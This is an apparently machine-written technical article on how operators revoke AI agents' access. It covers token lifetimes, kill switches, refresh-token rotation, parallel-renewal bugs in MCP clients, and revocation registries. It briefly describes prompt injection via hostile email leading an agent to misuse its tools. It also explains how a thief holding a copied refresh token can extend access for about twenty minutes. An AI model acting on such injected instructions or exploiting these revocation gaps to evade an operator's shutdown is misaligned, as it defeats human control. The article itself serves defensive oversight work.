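# Revoking an AI agent's access in real time: central registries, kill switches and refresh-token rotation

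## What revoking an agent's access involves

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions on other systems through tools, such as reading a mailbox or changing a database record. It reaches those systems with credentials that a person or organisation has given it. Revocation means withdrawing those credentials before they expire. An operator may need to do this because the task is over, a credential has leaked, or the agent is doing damage and must be stopped immediately.

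The need to revoke a program's access predates AI agents. OAuth 2.0, the standard that gives a program limited access to a service on someone's behalf, was developed partly to solve this problem. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the earlier practice, in which people gave their passwords to third-party applications and could cut one off only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. OAuth gives each application its own credential, so the user can revoke one without affecting the rest.

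Agent builders still largely use OAuth. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) treats an agent as another client application. South finds OAuth adequate for an agent that uses several tools inside one organisation while its user waits, but inadequate once the agent works unattended for long periods, crosses into other organisations' systems or delegates tasks to other agents. South calls revocation along such chains of delegation "largely unsolved". In its announcement of the paper, *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), the OpenID Foundation said OAuth had worked so far because agents were still simple. They stayed in one domain, behaved predictably and had people checking them often.

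### One tool call, from grant to effect

An office worker might set up an agent to handle customers' change-of-address emails. The agent reads email, updates a customer database and writes files, using access tokens that last ten minutes. It makes two calls a second, so each second of delay in cutting it off allows two more calls.

Hardt's standard has four roles. The user, or "resource owner", grants permission, and the agent is the client. An authorization server issues, renews and revokes tokens, and a resource server holds the data and accepts or refuses each token. Many deployments add a gateway between agents and tools that allows or refuses each call.

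1. The user signs in at the authorization server and approves the agent's access to the customer database.
2. The authorization server sends the agent an access token and, usually, a refresh token.
3. The agent passes the customer's mail and a list of available tools to the model, and the model returns a proposed call: replace this customer's address with the new one.
4. The agent's program attaches the access token and sends the call.
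5. The gateway checks the call against the operator's policy and forwards it.
6. The resource server checks the token and accepts the call.
7. The database stores the new address. This is the effect, the change outside the agent, and withdrawing a credential afterwards does not undo it.

The result goes back to the model, which proposes the next call, and the loop runs until the task is done. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practice for the internet's standards body, describes the same loop. It forbids giving the model any credentials, because hostile text in an email could trick the model into disclosing them. The agent's program therefore holds the token, and anyone who copies the token from there can make calls without the model.

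The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools, fits this scheme, with the tool server as the resource server and the agent's connecting component as the OAuth client. Two gaps matter for revocation. First, authorization was optional in the Model Context Protocol (2025), and tool servers running as local programs were to take their credentials from the environment instead. Second, a tool server often has to log in to another platform to do its work, and South notes that builders tend to handle this in their own ways. Revoking the agent's token does not affect that second login.

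### Why a revoked token can go on working

The access token is what the agent presents with each call. The refresh token lasts longer and has a single use: the agent sends it to the authorization server, never to a resource server, and gets a new access token back. If the authorization server refuses the exchange, the agent's access dies out as its current access tokens expire. (Many servers also replace the refresh token at every exchange, a practice known as rotation, which helps to expose theft.)

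How much the agent can do in the meantime depends on the form of its access token. The token may be a handle, a reference that the resource server has to look up with the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) points out that the authorization server can then revoke the token by changing its answer to the next lookup. Or the token may be self-contained, with signed permissions inside it that the resource server can check without asking any other server.

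In *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, Bertocci requires a resource server to check that a self-contained, signed token is of the right type, comes from the expected issuer, names the server as its audience, has a signature matching one of the issuer's keys, and has not expired. A revoked token passes all five checks until it expires. In *configurable token lifetimes*, Microsoft tells customers of its Entra identity service that access tokens can't be revoked and stay valid until they expire. Elsewhere, Microsoft advises applications to reject revoked tokens themselves.

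Checking with the issuer on every call adds a request to each one and stops all work whenever the issuer is unavailable. Central registries of revoked agents and tokens have the same drawbacks. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention two alternatives. The authorization server can notify resource servers directly, though no standard for this existed in 2013, or access tokens can be short-lived. Kasselman and colleagues go further and present short-lived credentials as a substitute for explicit revocation. With an agent that makes two calls a second, this substitute is weak unless the credentials expire very quickly.

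In practice they often are not. When Microsoft opened the setting to customers in *configurable token lifetimes in azuread are now public preview* (2016), access tokens lasted one hour by default, and customers could set a lifetime between ten minutes and a day. The ten minutes in the running example was therefore the strictest setting available. In its *Token Lifetime Policy*, the UK Ministry of Justice refuses to lengthen the one-hour default for its own applications, because with an eight-hour token it could not end a compromised session until the eight hours were up.

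A gap in the revocation standard adds to this problem. Lodderstedt and colleagues require authorization servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. A server can therefore comply fully and report success while the agent still has a working access token.

Revoking every token does not remove the agent. South distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, the permanent removal of the agent's identity and entitlements, and warns that an agent whose registration survives remains a dormant threat. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines four states for this purpose: registered, active, suspended and retired. An operator can suspend an agent quickly without deleting the records an investigation will need.

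### Why agents are harder to cut off than people

Agents act faster than people, so they can do more before a revocation takes effect. In a sixty-second delay, a person making one request a second gets about 60 through, while an agent making a hundred a second gets 6,000 through (Parakhin, *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, 2026). South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it earns the most clicks. Within seconds, the agent makes hundreds of calls, pausing campaigns and transferring funds. According to traces cited in *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), the median gap between an agent's requests to its model is near zero, compared with two to five seconds when a person is typing.

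Agents also run when nobody is watching, so the user who gave the instruction may be asleep when something goes wrong. South's example is onboarding a new employee, which takes days or weeks and outlasts any token tied to a user's session, so the agent needs a durable identity of its own. The Agentic AI Foundation likewise describes refresh tokens as part of the answer for long-running agent work. Both arrangements are reasonable, but they give an attacker more time to use a compromised agent.

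An agent often runs as several workers. A model can issue a batch of tool calls in a single step, as studied in *W&D* (2026), and it can pass subtasks to other agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent has changed the plan. If each worker has its own token, the operator has to find every token, and each has its own expiry time.

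The work also multiplies with the number of connected services. The mail agent needs access to three services, and since an access token normally names the resource it is for, the agent will usually hold three tokens. Within one company, a single authorization server may have issued all three. South's financial adviser is an agent that gathers a customer's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. But no single identity provider has authority over all three, so revoking the agent's access at the bank does not affect its access at the other two.

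### Why a code deploy is the wrong instrument

A resource server grants access based on the token it receives, not the version of the program that sent it. Changing the agent's code and releasing a new version, the usual way software teams stop a misbehaving program, therefore doesn't remove access from an old copy that is still running or from anyone using a stolen token with their own code. The calls also continue while the new version is built, tested and rolled out.

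There may also be nothing in the code to fix. Zhou and Zhang stress that an agent's sequence of actions forms at run time from a context that mixes instructions with whatever the agent has read. The range of possible actions can also grow without a deployment, if a tool server alters its tool descriptions or an agent approved for a calendar later gains access to payments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats this danger as grounds for fresh approval. Because these faults can appear without a code release, the remedy shouldn't depend on one.

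A deploy can also interrupt sessions that the operator doesn't want to stop. In the production traces behind *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), one coding agent handled 35,037 sessions in 24 hours. Replacing the program to stop one of those sessions would interrupt any others that were running. An operator can instead revoke access for the agent, the session or a single token. Once the access is gone, a deploy can still be used to repair a defect.

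### Where the delay comes from

Between the first wrong action and the last one lie six intervals, and different people and machines control them.

The first step is to detect a reason for revoking access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists events that should trigger revocation, including task completion, a change of prompt or model, a leaked credential, abnormal call patterns and poisoned memory (false information planted in what the agent stores for later use). The system running a task can register its completion at once, but poisoned memory may go unnoticed for weeks. Then a person or an automatic rule has to decide whether to revoke access. A person on call needs to wake up and read the alert first. An automatic rule can decide immediately, but it will stop some agents that were doing nothing wrong.

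Recording means that the authorization server, or another central system, stores the fact that the permission has ended. Propagation means sending that fact everywhere it is needed. Lodderstedt and colleagues concede that for a while some servers may have received the update and others not, and ask implementers to keep the interval short. But Microsoft's provisioning service, which among other things removes accounts from connected applications, typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. An application that depends on that service could accept 2,400 to 4,800 calls from the mail agent between runs.

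Enforcement begins when a gateway or resource server refuses a call. The earlier steps have no effect on a resource server that checks only signatures and expiry times, which will keep accepting the token until it expires. Even after a server starts refusing calls, some work is still in progress: calls accepted earlier, queued messages, and retries of operations whose outcome nobody could confirm.

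*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the technical part of this path into more stages. These are the issuer's record, queueing, acknowledgement and storage by a receiver, enforcement at every gateway, and finally the absence of new effects. The finer division is useful because a "revoked" message on an operator's screen can correspond to any of these stages.

Suppose the mail agent starts writing wrong addresses at 10:00. An alarm for abnormal calls goes off at 10:04, and the person on duty decides to revoke access at 10:06. The authorization server records the decision at once, but the database server checks only signatures and still accepts the token the agent renewed just before 10:06. The wrong addresses stop when that token expires at 10:16. Of the 1,920 calls in those sixteen minutes, 720 came before the decision to revoke, so better revocation would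 not have prevented them.

### Estimating what still gets through

The residual window is the time between the decision to revoke and the last call that is still accepted. It leaves out detection and the decision itself, which makes it a measure of the revocation mechanism alone. A simple estimate follows:

calls that can still take effect = call rate × residual window + calls already accepted but unfinished

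Parakhin published the first term as call rate times token lifetime and called it "velocity vulnerability". He simulated a hundred calls per time step with a sixty-step token lifetime, and every run returned exactly 6,000 unauthorised calls. This result confirms the multiplication, which is sound, but it is not evidence about deployed systems.

If the authorization server refuses all renewals from the moment of decision, the window for the mail agent is at most 600 seconds. The average is 300 seconds if the decision falls at a random point in the token's life. If the server still allows renewals, the window has no fixed end.

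| Access-token lifetime | Most calls accepted after the decision | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,200 | 600 |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| 8 hours | 57,600 | 28,800 |
| 24 hours | 172,800 | 86,400 |

Early renewal and allowances for clock differences both raise these figures. The Ministry of Justice, like many others, tells developers to renew tokens before they expire. An agent that renews a ten-minute token after eight minutes always has at least two minutes left, so its average rises from 600 calls to 720. Bertocci lets resource servers accept a token past its expiry, usually by no more than a few minutes, to allow for clocks that disagree. Two minutes of leeway would raise the mail agent's maximum to 1,440 calls.

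The steady rate of two calls a second, on the other hand, makes the estimate too high for much real work. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, 70% of the tool calls by Anthropic's Claude finished in under a second, but the average across the agents studied was 16.8 seconds because a small share of calls ran for minutes. Sessions in the traces of *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* also spent far more time waiting than executing, and an agent that is idle when the operator revokes its access may make no further calls. The estimate is best read as what a busy agent can do, which is still useful because an operator is likely to be stopping a busy one.

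Call duration can also be used to estimate the second term. The average number of calls in progress equals the call rate times the average duration. If calls last half a second, the mail agent has one in progress on average. At the average duration in *TraceLab*, it would have about 34, far more parallel work than reading mail and updating records should need.

Shortening the window reduces the total. South suggests also limiting the number of operations a credential allows. Parakhin works out that with a limit of 50 calls, a revoked agent can make at most 50 more, however fast it runs. The limit applies to each credential, so the mail agent, with its three tokens, could make 150. The agent would also have to return to the authorization server after every 50 calls on a token, which is every 25 seconds if it makes two calls a second, all to one service. Something other than the agent also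 has to count the calls, and checking a token's signature doesn't do this.

### Stopping the process, the model or the tools

An operator can stop an agent by cutting off its access to the model, cutting off its access to its tools, or ending its process. Kasselman and colleagues describe the model and the tools as separate services, each of which authenticates the agent and decides whether to serve it. Kill switches, which let an operator stop an agent at once, differ in which of these three things they do.

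Ending the agent's process is the most familiar step, but it guarantees the least. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, argue that seeing a process exit shows only that one process has ended. Tasks handed to remote workers, scheduled jobs, queued messages and delegated credentials can all outlive it. If the mail agent has already scheduled tonight's file export, the export will still run. Anyone with a copy of the agent's access tokens can also use them until their ten-minute lifetime ends.

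Without access to the model, the agent's program cannot get new steps, but it can still carry out the ones it already has. If the model's last reply contained a batch of twenty database updates, the program may send all twenty. Sub-agents that use a different model provider continue as before.

If there is time for only one step, it should be withdrawing the agent's access to its tools, because this most directly stops its actions and doesn't need its cooperation. The agent keeps running, however, and may retry the refused calls, run up model charges, or use a tool that the revocation did not cover. It also keeps any customer data it has already read. Cutting off access abruptly can leave a task half done, for example with a new address saved in the database but the matching file never written.

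## Refresh tokens: refusing renewal and detecting theft

The simplest way for an operator to withdraw an agent's access is to have the authorization server refuse its refresh token, and let its current access tokens expire. This requires no changes to the agent, the gateway or the resource servers, because every renewal already goes through the authorization server.

### What a revocation request does

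RFC 7009, the revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, defines a request that a client can send when it no longer needs a token. The request goes to the authorization server over an encrypted connection and contains the token, an optional hint about its type, and the client's identification. A confidential client, such as an agent on a company's own server, can keep a secret and uses it to prove its identity. A public client, such as an agent on an office worker's laptop, can't keep one safely and sends only its identifier. The server then does the following:

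1. It checks the client's credentials, if the client has any.
2. It checks that it issued the token to this client, and otherwise refuses the request.
3. It invalidates the token immediately.
4. If the token is a refresh token and the server is able to revoke access tokens, it should also invalidate all access tokens from the same grant. If the token is an access token, the server may revoke the refresh token too.
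5. It replies with the status code 200, which means success.

Step 4 is optional. If an operator revokes only the access token, the agent may use its refresh token to get another one within seconds. The operator should therefore revoke the refresh token, and should find out beforehand whether the server also invalidates access tokens when that happens.

A reply of 200 doesn't prove that the server has revoked a working token. The server also sends it when the submitted token was already invalid, because the client could do nothing useful with an error. This can mislead an operator whose server replaces refresh tokens at every renewal. If the operator submits a copy of the refresh token that the mail agent had at 10:00, and the agent has since exchanged it for a new one, the server may treat the old token as invalid, reply with 200 and leave the new one working. If the server replies with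 503, which means that the service is unavailable, the client must assume that the token still exists, and may try again later.

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the standard for cleanup, such as when a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and they note that it is not generally meant to counter token theft. Only the client that received a token may request its revocation, and a compromised agent has no reason to do so. In an emergency, the operator will usually have to end the grant through the authorization server's administrative controls. The standard allows for this by instructing clients to expect that a token may become invalid at any time.

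### The minutes that remain

If the server revokes only the refresh token, the mail agent can keep using its access token for up to ten minutes and 1,200 calls, or half that on average. When its access token expires, the agent sends its refresh token and receives the error "invalid_grant". Only a check on the access token itself, such as a lookup in a central registry, can end its access sooner.

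The mail agent's three access tokens, one for each service, may not expire together. If their renewal times are random, the average number of remaining calls is still 600, but the last token expires an average of seven and a half minutes after the revocation. An operator who watches only the customer database could see the calls stop there while the agent is still writing files.

### What shorter lifetimes cost

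Shortening the access-token lifetime proportionally reduces the number of calls an agent can still make after the authorization server refuses renewal, but it adds work for the server. If each agent has one access token, the number of renewals per second is the number of agents divided by the token lifetime in seconds. For example, 10,000 agents that renew every five minutes generate about 33 renewals per second (10,000 / 300).

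| Access-token lifetime | Renewals a second for 10,000 agents | Most calls per agent after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17 | 1,200 |
| 5 minutes | 33 | 600 |
| 1 minute | 167 | 120 |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 20 |

Three tokens per agent would triple the renewals, but renewing would still put less load on the issuer than checking every call with it, which would require 20,000 lookups a second for the same 10,000 agents. A load of 33 renewals a second is modest, though a server that replaces refresh tokens must write a new record each time, not just read an existing one.

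Outages are the more serious problem. When the authorization server goes down, agents stop as their access tokens expire. With five-minute tokens, a two-minute outage stops about 4,000 of the 10,000 agents, and a five-minute outage stops them all. If the tokens lasted an hour, a two-minute outage would stop about 330. When the server comes back, the waiting agents would all try to renew at once, so they need to spread their attempts over time.

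Renewing early keeps short outages from interrupting agents, but it weakens revocation. If agents renew their five-minute tokens after three minutes, they have two minutes to retry before the tokens expire. However, renewals rise to 56 a second, and the average residual window grows from two and a half minutes to three and a half. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave this choice to each provider's risk analysis. A lifetime of a minute or two seems worth the extra load for an agent that can move money, while an hour may be acceptable for one that only reads a calendar.

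### How rotation exposes a copied token

Short-lived access tokens make the refresh token more important, because whoever holds it can keep getting new access tokens. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) calls refresh tokens an attractive target because each one represents everything the user has allowed the client to do.

Refresh-token rotation makes each refresh token valid for a single exchange. At 10:10 the mail agent sends its first refresh token, RT1, to the authorization server and gets back a new access token and a new refresh token, RT2. At 10:20 it exchanges RT2 for RT3. The server invalidates each refresh token when it issues the next one, but keeps a record of which token came from which. All the refresh tokens descended from the original grant form a token family.

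If someone copies a refresh token, the server will eventually receive it twice, once from the thief and once from the legitimate client. Auth0's *Refresh Token Rotation*, the documentation of a widely used identity service, describes what happens when the thief uses it first and when the client does. Suppose a thief copies RT1 from the office worker's laptop at 10:05.

If the agent renews before the thief does:

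1. At 10:10 the agent exchanges RT1 for RT2.
2. At 10:13 the thief sends RT1.
3. The server finds that RT1 is already spent. It refuses the thief and invalidates RT2.
4. The agent carries on with its current access token until 10:20. It then sends RT2, and the server refuses it.
5. The user has to sign in and approve the agent again.

The thief gets nothing. If the thief waits until 10:25, the agent is already holding RT3, and the server invalidates that one.

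If the thief renews before the agent does:

1. At 10:06 the thief exchanges RT1 for RT2 and an access token that lasts until 10:16.
2. At 10:10 the agent, whose own access token has expired, sends RT1.
3. The server finds that RT1 is spent. It refuses the agent and invalidates RT2.
4. The thief can use the stolen access until 10:16, but can't renew it.
5. The user has to sign in and approve the agent again.

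A careful thief could keep access for longer by renewing again just before the agent does. If the thief exchanged RT2 for RT3 at 10:09, the new access token would last until 10:19. The server would invalidate RT3 at 10:10, but the access token would still work for another nine minutes. In the worst case, a thief who copies a refresh token as soon as the server issues it has nearly twenty minutes of access, ten before the agent's next renewal and ten after it. That is enough for about 2,400 calls at the mail agent's pace, and a thief could make calls faster than that.

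The server invalidates the whole family, even though only one party has done anything wrong, because it can't determine which party that is, as Lodderstedt and colleagues explain in their best-practice document. Whether the agent or the thief uses the token first, the server receives a valid token followed by a second copy of it, and a public client has no secret that would distinguish the two senders. If the server refused only the second sender, it would stop a thief who came second, but a thief who came first would keep a working token while the agent was locked out. Invalidating the active token stops the thief in both cases.

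Access then requires a new sign-in, which is a minor interruption for a person at a browser. An agent working overnight may have to wait until morning for someone to approve it again, with its task half done.

### What rotation does not detect

Rotation detects copied refresh tokens, but it does not detect bad behaviour or tell an agent to stop. If the mail agent is writing wrong addresses, it still exchanges RT1 for RT2 and RT2 for RT3, using each token once, so the authorization server has no reason to refuse it. The same is true if a hostile email has tricked the model into misusing its tools. Someone still has to notice the problem and revoke the grant. The family records make revocation easier, because the server can invalidate the current refresh token without the operator having to supply it.

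Reuse detection also doesn't catch a thief who copies only an access token, because no refresh token is sent twice. The stolen token expires within ten minutes, but the thief keeps access if they can copy each new one from the same place.

The most dangerous gap arises when the agent stops renewing. If a thief takes RT1 and the agent then finishes its task, the thief can go on exchanging tokens without any token being presented twice. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend in their best-practice document that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but the thief's renewals prevent that expiry. If an operator responds to a suspected theft by shutting down the agent's process without also revoking its grant, the thief can keep renewing, and the agent can no longer expose the theft by trying to renew.

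### Binding tokens to a key

RFC 9700 requires authorization servers to protect public clients' refresh tokens by rotating them, binding each one to a cryptographic key that the client holds, or both. A client must prove that it holds the key whenever it uses a bound token. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client signs a short message with each request. With mutual TLS, it proves that it holds a certificate's private key when it opens the encrypted connection.

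If the mail agent's RT1 is key-bound, a thief who copies RT1 but not the key fails at the first attempt. The server can refuse the thief without cutting off the agent, so nobody has to sign in again. The same document also recommends key binding for access tokens. A copied access token is then useless to the thief, whereas rotation would leave it working until it expired.

Key binding is only as secure as the key. An attacker who controls the laptop may also be able to copy the key or make the agent's own program sign requests. A misbehaving agent signs with its own key and passes every check, so neither key binding nor rotation replaces revocation.

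Operators who run agents on their own servers can get a similar benefit by registering them as confidential clients. OAuth requires that only the client that received a refresh token can use it, and a confidential client has to prove its identity to do so. A thief would need the client's credential as well as the refresh token. RFC 9700 recommends using a key pair as the credential, so that the authorization server doesn't have to store a secret that could leak.

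### When parallel workers set off the alarm

Rotation depends on a refresh token having only one user at a time, which is often not the case with agents. If the mail agent sends twenty database updates just after its access token has expired, the resource server refuses all twenty. A poorly written client then sends RT1 to the authorization server once for each refusal. The authorization server accepts the first request, treats the second as theft and invalidates the token family.

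The Model Context Protocol's TypeScript software development kit (SDK) has had this fault. When two requests reached the same tool server together, each received a 401 status code because the server rejected its access token. Each then called the SDK's authorization function, which sent the stored refresh token without checking whether another renewal was already in progress. With services that rotate refresh tokens, such as Atlassian and Asana, the server treated the second renewal request as a replay and revoked the whole token family. The connection stayed broken until the user authorized it again by hand. The fault is easy to reproduce by letting an access token expire, or replacing it with an invalid one, and then sending two requests at once.

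It is unclear whether the SDK's developers have fixed it. Releasebot's *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists two changes to token renewal in October 2026. One stops a client from retrying without limit after a 401 when it connects, and the other lets a client name the permissions it wants when it renews. Neither makes parallel requests share a renewal. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation for version 2 of the SDK, a client gets one chance to renew after a 401, then retries the request once. That limit applies to each request, so it would not by itself keep two requests from renewing at the same time. An earlier release may contain a fix, and the two-request test can quickly show whether a particular version is safe.

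Coding agents have had the same trouble on a larger scale, because people run several of them at once. *Claude Code MCP Unauthorized*, Mercer's article for the tool vendor Aident, relays a user's report about versions 2.1.222 and 2.1.226 of Anthropic's Claude Code. Several sessions started within seconds of each other and read the same stored refresh token. One renewed successfully, another received "invalid_grant", and every session then needed authorization again. According to MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude*, Anthropic had already fixed a related problem in version 2.1.136, where refresh tokens got lost when several tool servers renewed at once, but that fix evidently didn't prevent collisions between sessions.

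Even rare collisions can cut off an agent that runs all day. With ten-minute access tokens, it renews 144 times in 24 hours. If one renewal in a hundred collides, the agent has a 76% chance of losing its access within the day. With five-minute tokens, it renews 288 times and the chance is 94%. Shortening token lifetimes to speed up revocation therefore makes this fault more urgent to fix.

False alarms also weaken security, because an operator who sees several a week will probably stop treating alarms as evidence of theft. Auth0 logs each detected reuse, but these logs are useful only if most of the entries reflect real thefts.

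### Sharing one renewal

The best remedy is for the client to renew once and share the result. Classmethod's *Solved duplicate OAuth token refresh race condition in Node.js using Promise-based locking* describes how to do this within a single program. The first request that needs a new token starts the renewal and stores a reference to it. Any other request that finds the reference waits for the same result. The program clears the reference when the renewal ends, whether or not it succeeded, so that a failure doesn't block later attempts. The developer had found the same fault in separate clients for Microsoft's and Box's services and concluded that the problem was structural.

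This doesn't help when the workers are separate programs, because they don't share memory. The Model Context Protocol's Python SDK has a similar limit. Parallel requests wait for a renewal in progress if they run in the same event loop (the part of a Python program that schedules its tasks), but several operating-system threads can't safely share one set of credentials.

Separate programs on one computer need a lock that all of them respect. Each worker would go through these steps:

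1. It finds that its access token has expired, or is about to.
2. It takes the lock, waiting if another worker has it.
3. It reads the stored tokens again. If another worker has already renewed them, it uses the new access token and releases the lock.
4. Otherwise, it sends the refresh token to the authorization server.
5. It saves the new access token and refresh token, and only then releases the lock.

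Without step 3, the lock would only put the workers in a queue, and each would send the same spent token in turn.

RIKEN's *fix(auth): serialise the token refresh across processes* describes how the Japanese research institute prevented simultaneous token refreshes in a program called mdrs. The old lock worked only within a single process, so processes running at the same time each sent the same refresh token. The new lock works across all processes and covers every step from reading the tokens to saving them. A quick check beforehand lets ordinary requests skip the lock. The program also had a fault in how it saved tokens. Opening the file for writing emptied it first, so any process that read it at that moment found no tokens and discarded the session. The program now writes to a temporary file.

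A lock can also fail to prevent conflicts if it covers only one of the services that share a refresh token. In *Running into 'invalid_grant' issues with MRRT*, a developer posting as robin.martin reports errors when a web application contacted several services at once. Auth0 allows one refresh token to be used for several services, but its browser library took a separate lock for each service, so parallel renewals could still send the same token. If one refresh token served the mail agent's mailbox, database and file store, the agent would need a single lock for that token rather than one for each service.

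Waiting for a lock takes little time. A log from the code editor Cursor, posted in May 2026 in *Cursor does not refresh OAuth access tokens for MCP Servers*, shows the program taking a lock, renewing a token, saving it and releasing the lock in 165 milliseconds. A wait that short would barely slow the mail agent, which makes two calls a second.

Workers on different computers need either a shared lock service or a single service that holds the refresh token and gives them only access tokens, because a lock in a local file works only on one machine. The single token service is better for revocation because it keeps the refresh token in one place and off the workers' machines. Mercer suggests a similar arrangement for Claude Code, with one long-running process responsible for each connection. The operator could also give every worker its own grant, and so its own token family. The workers then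 can't collide over a refresh token, but the operator has to revoke every grant to stop them all.

### Whether the server should allow a grace period

Many operators can't change the client. The authorization server can instead accept a refresh token for a grace period, typically a few seconds, after replacing it. Parallel workers can then all renew without triggering theft detection.

A grace period also covers lost replies, which no lock can prevent. If the server exchanges RT1 for RT2 but the connection drops before the reply reaches the agent, the agent still has RT1 and tries it again. That retry looks the same as a thief using a stolen token.

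The objection to a grace period is that it also helps a thief. Members of the OAuth standards group discussed this in October 2020, in a thread that includes Preibisch (2020), *Implementation questions around refresh token rotation*. Aaron Parecki worried that attacks within a grace period would be hard to detect. David Waite agreed that it hides the collision that rotation is supposed to reveal, and added that it may not even prevent the false alarms. If the server gives two workers different replacement tokens and keeps only one valid, the agent may save the invalid one and fail at its next renewal.

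The loss of detection depends on the length of the grace period and on what the server sends back. With a grace period of 30 seconds, a thief who uses RT1 at a random moment in the ten minutes before the agent's renewal has a 5% chance of going unnoticed. A thief who can observe when the agent renews has a much better chance. If the server then gives the thief and the agent separate replacements and keeps both valid, each can keep renewing independently, and the theft may never be detected. If it gives both of them the same RT2, both will try to use it at the next renewal, which gives the server another chance to detect the theft.

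Waite preferred to turn rotation off for a faulty client until its developers fixed it, so that the exception was at least deliberate. Preibisch described a compromise that his customers had used for a few clients, in which the server returned the same refresh token each time with a new expiry date and usually limited it to one permission. If the token never changes, though, the server can't detect theft from its reuse. Under RFC 9700, a server can now make either exception for a public client only if it binds the refresh tokens to a key.

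If the operator controls the agent's code, sharing one renewal is better than a grace period because it removes the false alarms without hiding real theft. A few seconds of grace may still be worthwhile in case a reply is lost, provided the server returns the same replacement token each time and logs every use. A grace period of several minutes would cover much of the ten-minute cycle and defeat the purpose of rotation.

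### What the Model Context Protocol requires

In the protocol version dated 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorization servers to rotate the refresh tokens of public clients. This is stricter than RFC 9700 because the document does not mention key binding, which RFC 9700 allows as an alternative. Developers of agents that connect to tool servers from a laptop should therefore expect rotation and need to handle parallel renewals correctly. The document recommends short-lived access tokens but sets no maximum lifetime, so two servers that follow the recommendation can still differ greatly in how long an access token keeps working after revocation.

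Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also requires clients to keep refresh tokens confidential in storage and in transit. Clients must not assume they will receive a refresh token, because the authorization server decides whether to issue one. The specification doesn't list coordinating parallel renewals among clients' duties, although the rotation requirement makes it necessary. It also doesn't list RFC 7009, which defines token revocation, among its underlying standards. Operators therefore shouldn't count on every authorization server that follows the protocol having a revocation endpoint, and should test for one before they need it.

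The rules for clients are new. A contributor to the protocol explains their origin in *mcp refresh token gap*, published by Arcade.dev, which makes software for running agents. Earlier versions of the protocol had little guidance on refresh tokens, and clients treated them inconsistently. Some never requested one, so Arcade.dev's software never issued them one. The fault was easy to miss in a demonstration because the first access token worked, but by the next morning it had expired and the connection failed.

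A client without a refresh token is easier to revoke, because its access ends when its current access token expires unless the user signs in again. But builders frustrated by repeated sign-ins may make the access token last longer. With a 24-hour access token and no refresh token, there is no renewal to refuse, so the mail agent could keep working for up to a day after the decision to revoke.

### Agents that have no refresh token

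Some agents act for themselves and not for a particular user. A nightly agent that checks a company's database for errors has no user to approve it, so it signs in to the authorization server with its own client credentials, such as a secret or a private key, and receives an access token. When the token expires, it signs in again. Hardt's original OAuth standard advises servers not to issue a refresh token in this case, because the agent can use its credentials to get a new access token.

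Refusing renewal works here too, but the operator has to disable the client or its credentials at the authorization server. The residual window is the same as before. Disabling credentials that several agents share stops all of those agents, so each agent needs its own registration if the operator wants to be able to stop it alone.

Theft is harder to detect because client credentials stay the same from one renewal to the next. A thief and the agent can both sign in with the same secret all year without either presenting an already-used refresh token. The operator has to rely on other evidence, such as sign-ins from an unfamiliar address or more access tokens than the agent could need. An agent with ten-minute access tokens should sign in about six times an hour for each service, so a steady twelve would be a reason to investigate.

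## Central registries checked at the time of use

Refusing a refresh token still leaves the mail agent with up to ten minutes of access, because the resource servers don't check its access token against the operator's latest decision. A revocation registry closes this gap. It is a central record of agents, sessions or tokens that are no longer valid, and a gateway or resource server checks it before accepting a call.

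### What a registry records

An operator may want to stop everything an agent does, or only part of it. The choice determines which record to change.

| Record | What changing it stops |
|---|---|
| Agent | All the mail agent's work, at every service that consults the registry |
| Session | One run, such as this morning's batch of address changes |
| Token | Access to one service, until the agent gets a new token |
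| Permission | One kind of action, such as writing to the customer database |

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a registry of agents. The registry stores each agent's identifier and version, the identities the agent may use when running, its owner's contact details, its risk class and its state (active, revoked or deprecated).

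An operator can change an agent's state without a deploy because the gateway already refuses any agent whose state isn't "active", and it reads the state while running. When the operator changes the mail agent's state to "revoked", the gateway starts refusing that agent's calls once it reads the new record. The agent's program stays the same, and other agents keep working.

An agent's call must carry something that matches its record in the registry, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends giving each running instance of an agent its own identity.

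### Asking the issuer about each call

The most direct design is for the resource server to ask the authorization server about every token it receives. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines a standard request for this. With the mail agent, it works as follows:

1. The agent sends a call and its access token to the customer database's server.
2. The database server sends the token to the authorization server, along with credentials of its own.
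3. The authorization server checks that it issued the token, that the token has neither expired nor been revoked, and that it is valid at this database.
4. The authorization server replies with a field called "active", which is either true or false. If it is true, the reply may also list the token's permissions, its user and its expiry time.
5. The database server accepts or refuses the call.

Once the authorization server records a revocation, the agent's next call fails. This also works with self-contained tokens, because the database server can check a token's status with the authorization server even if it can verify the signature itself.

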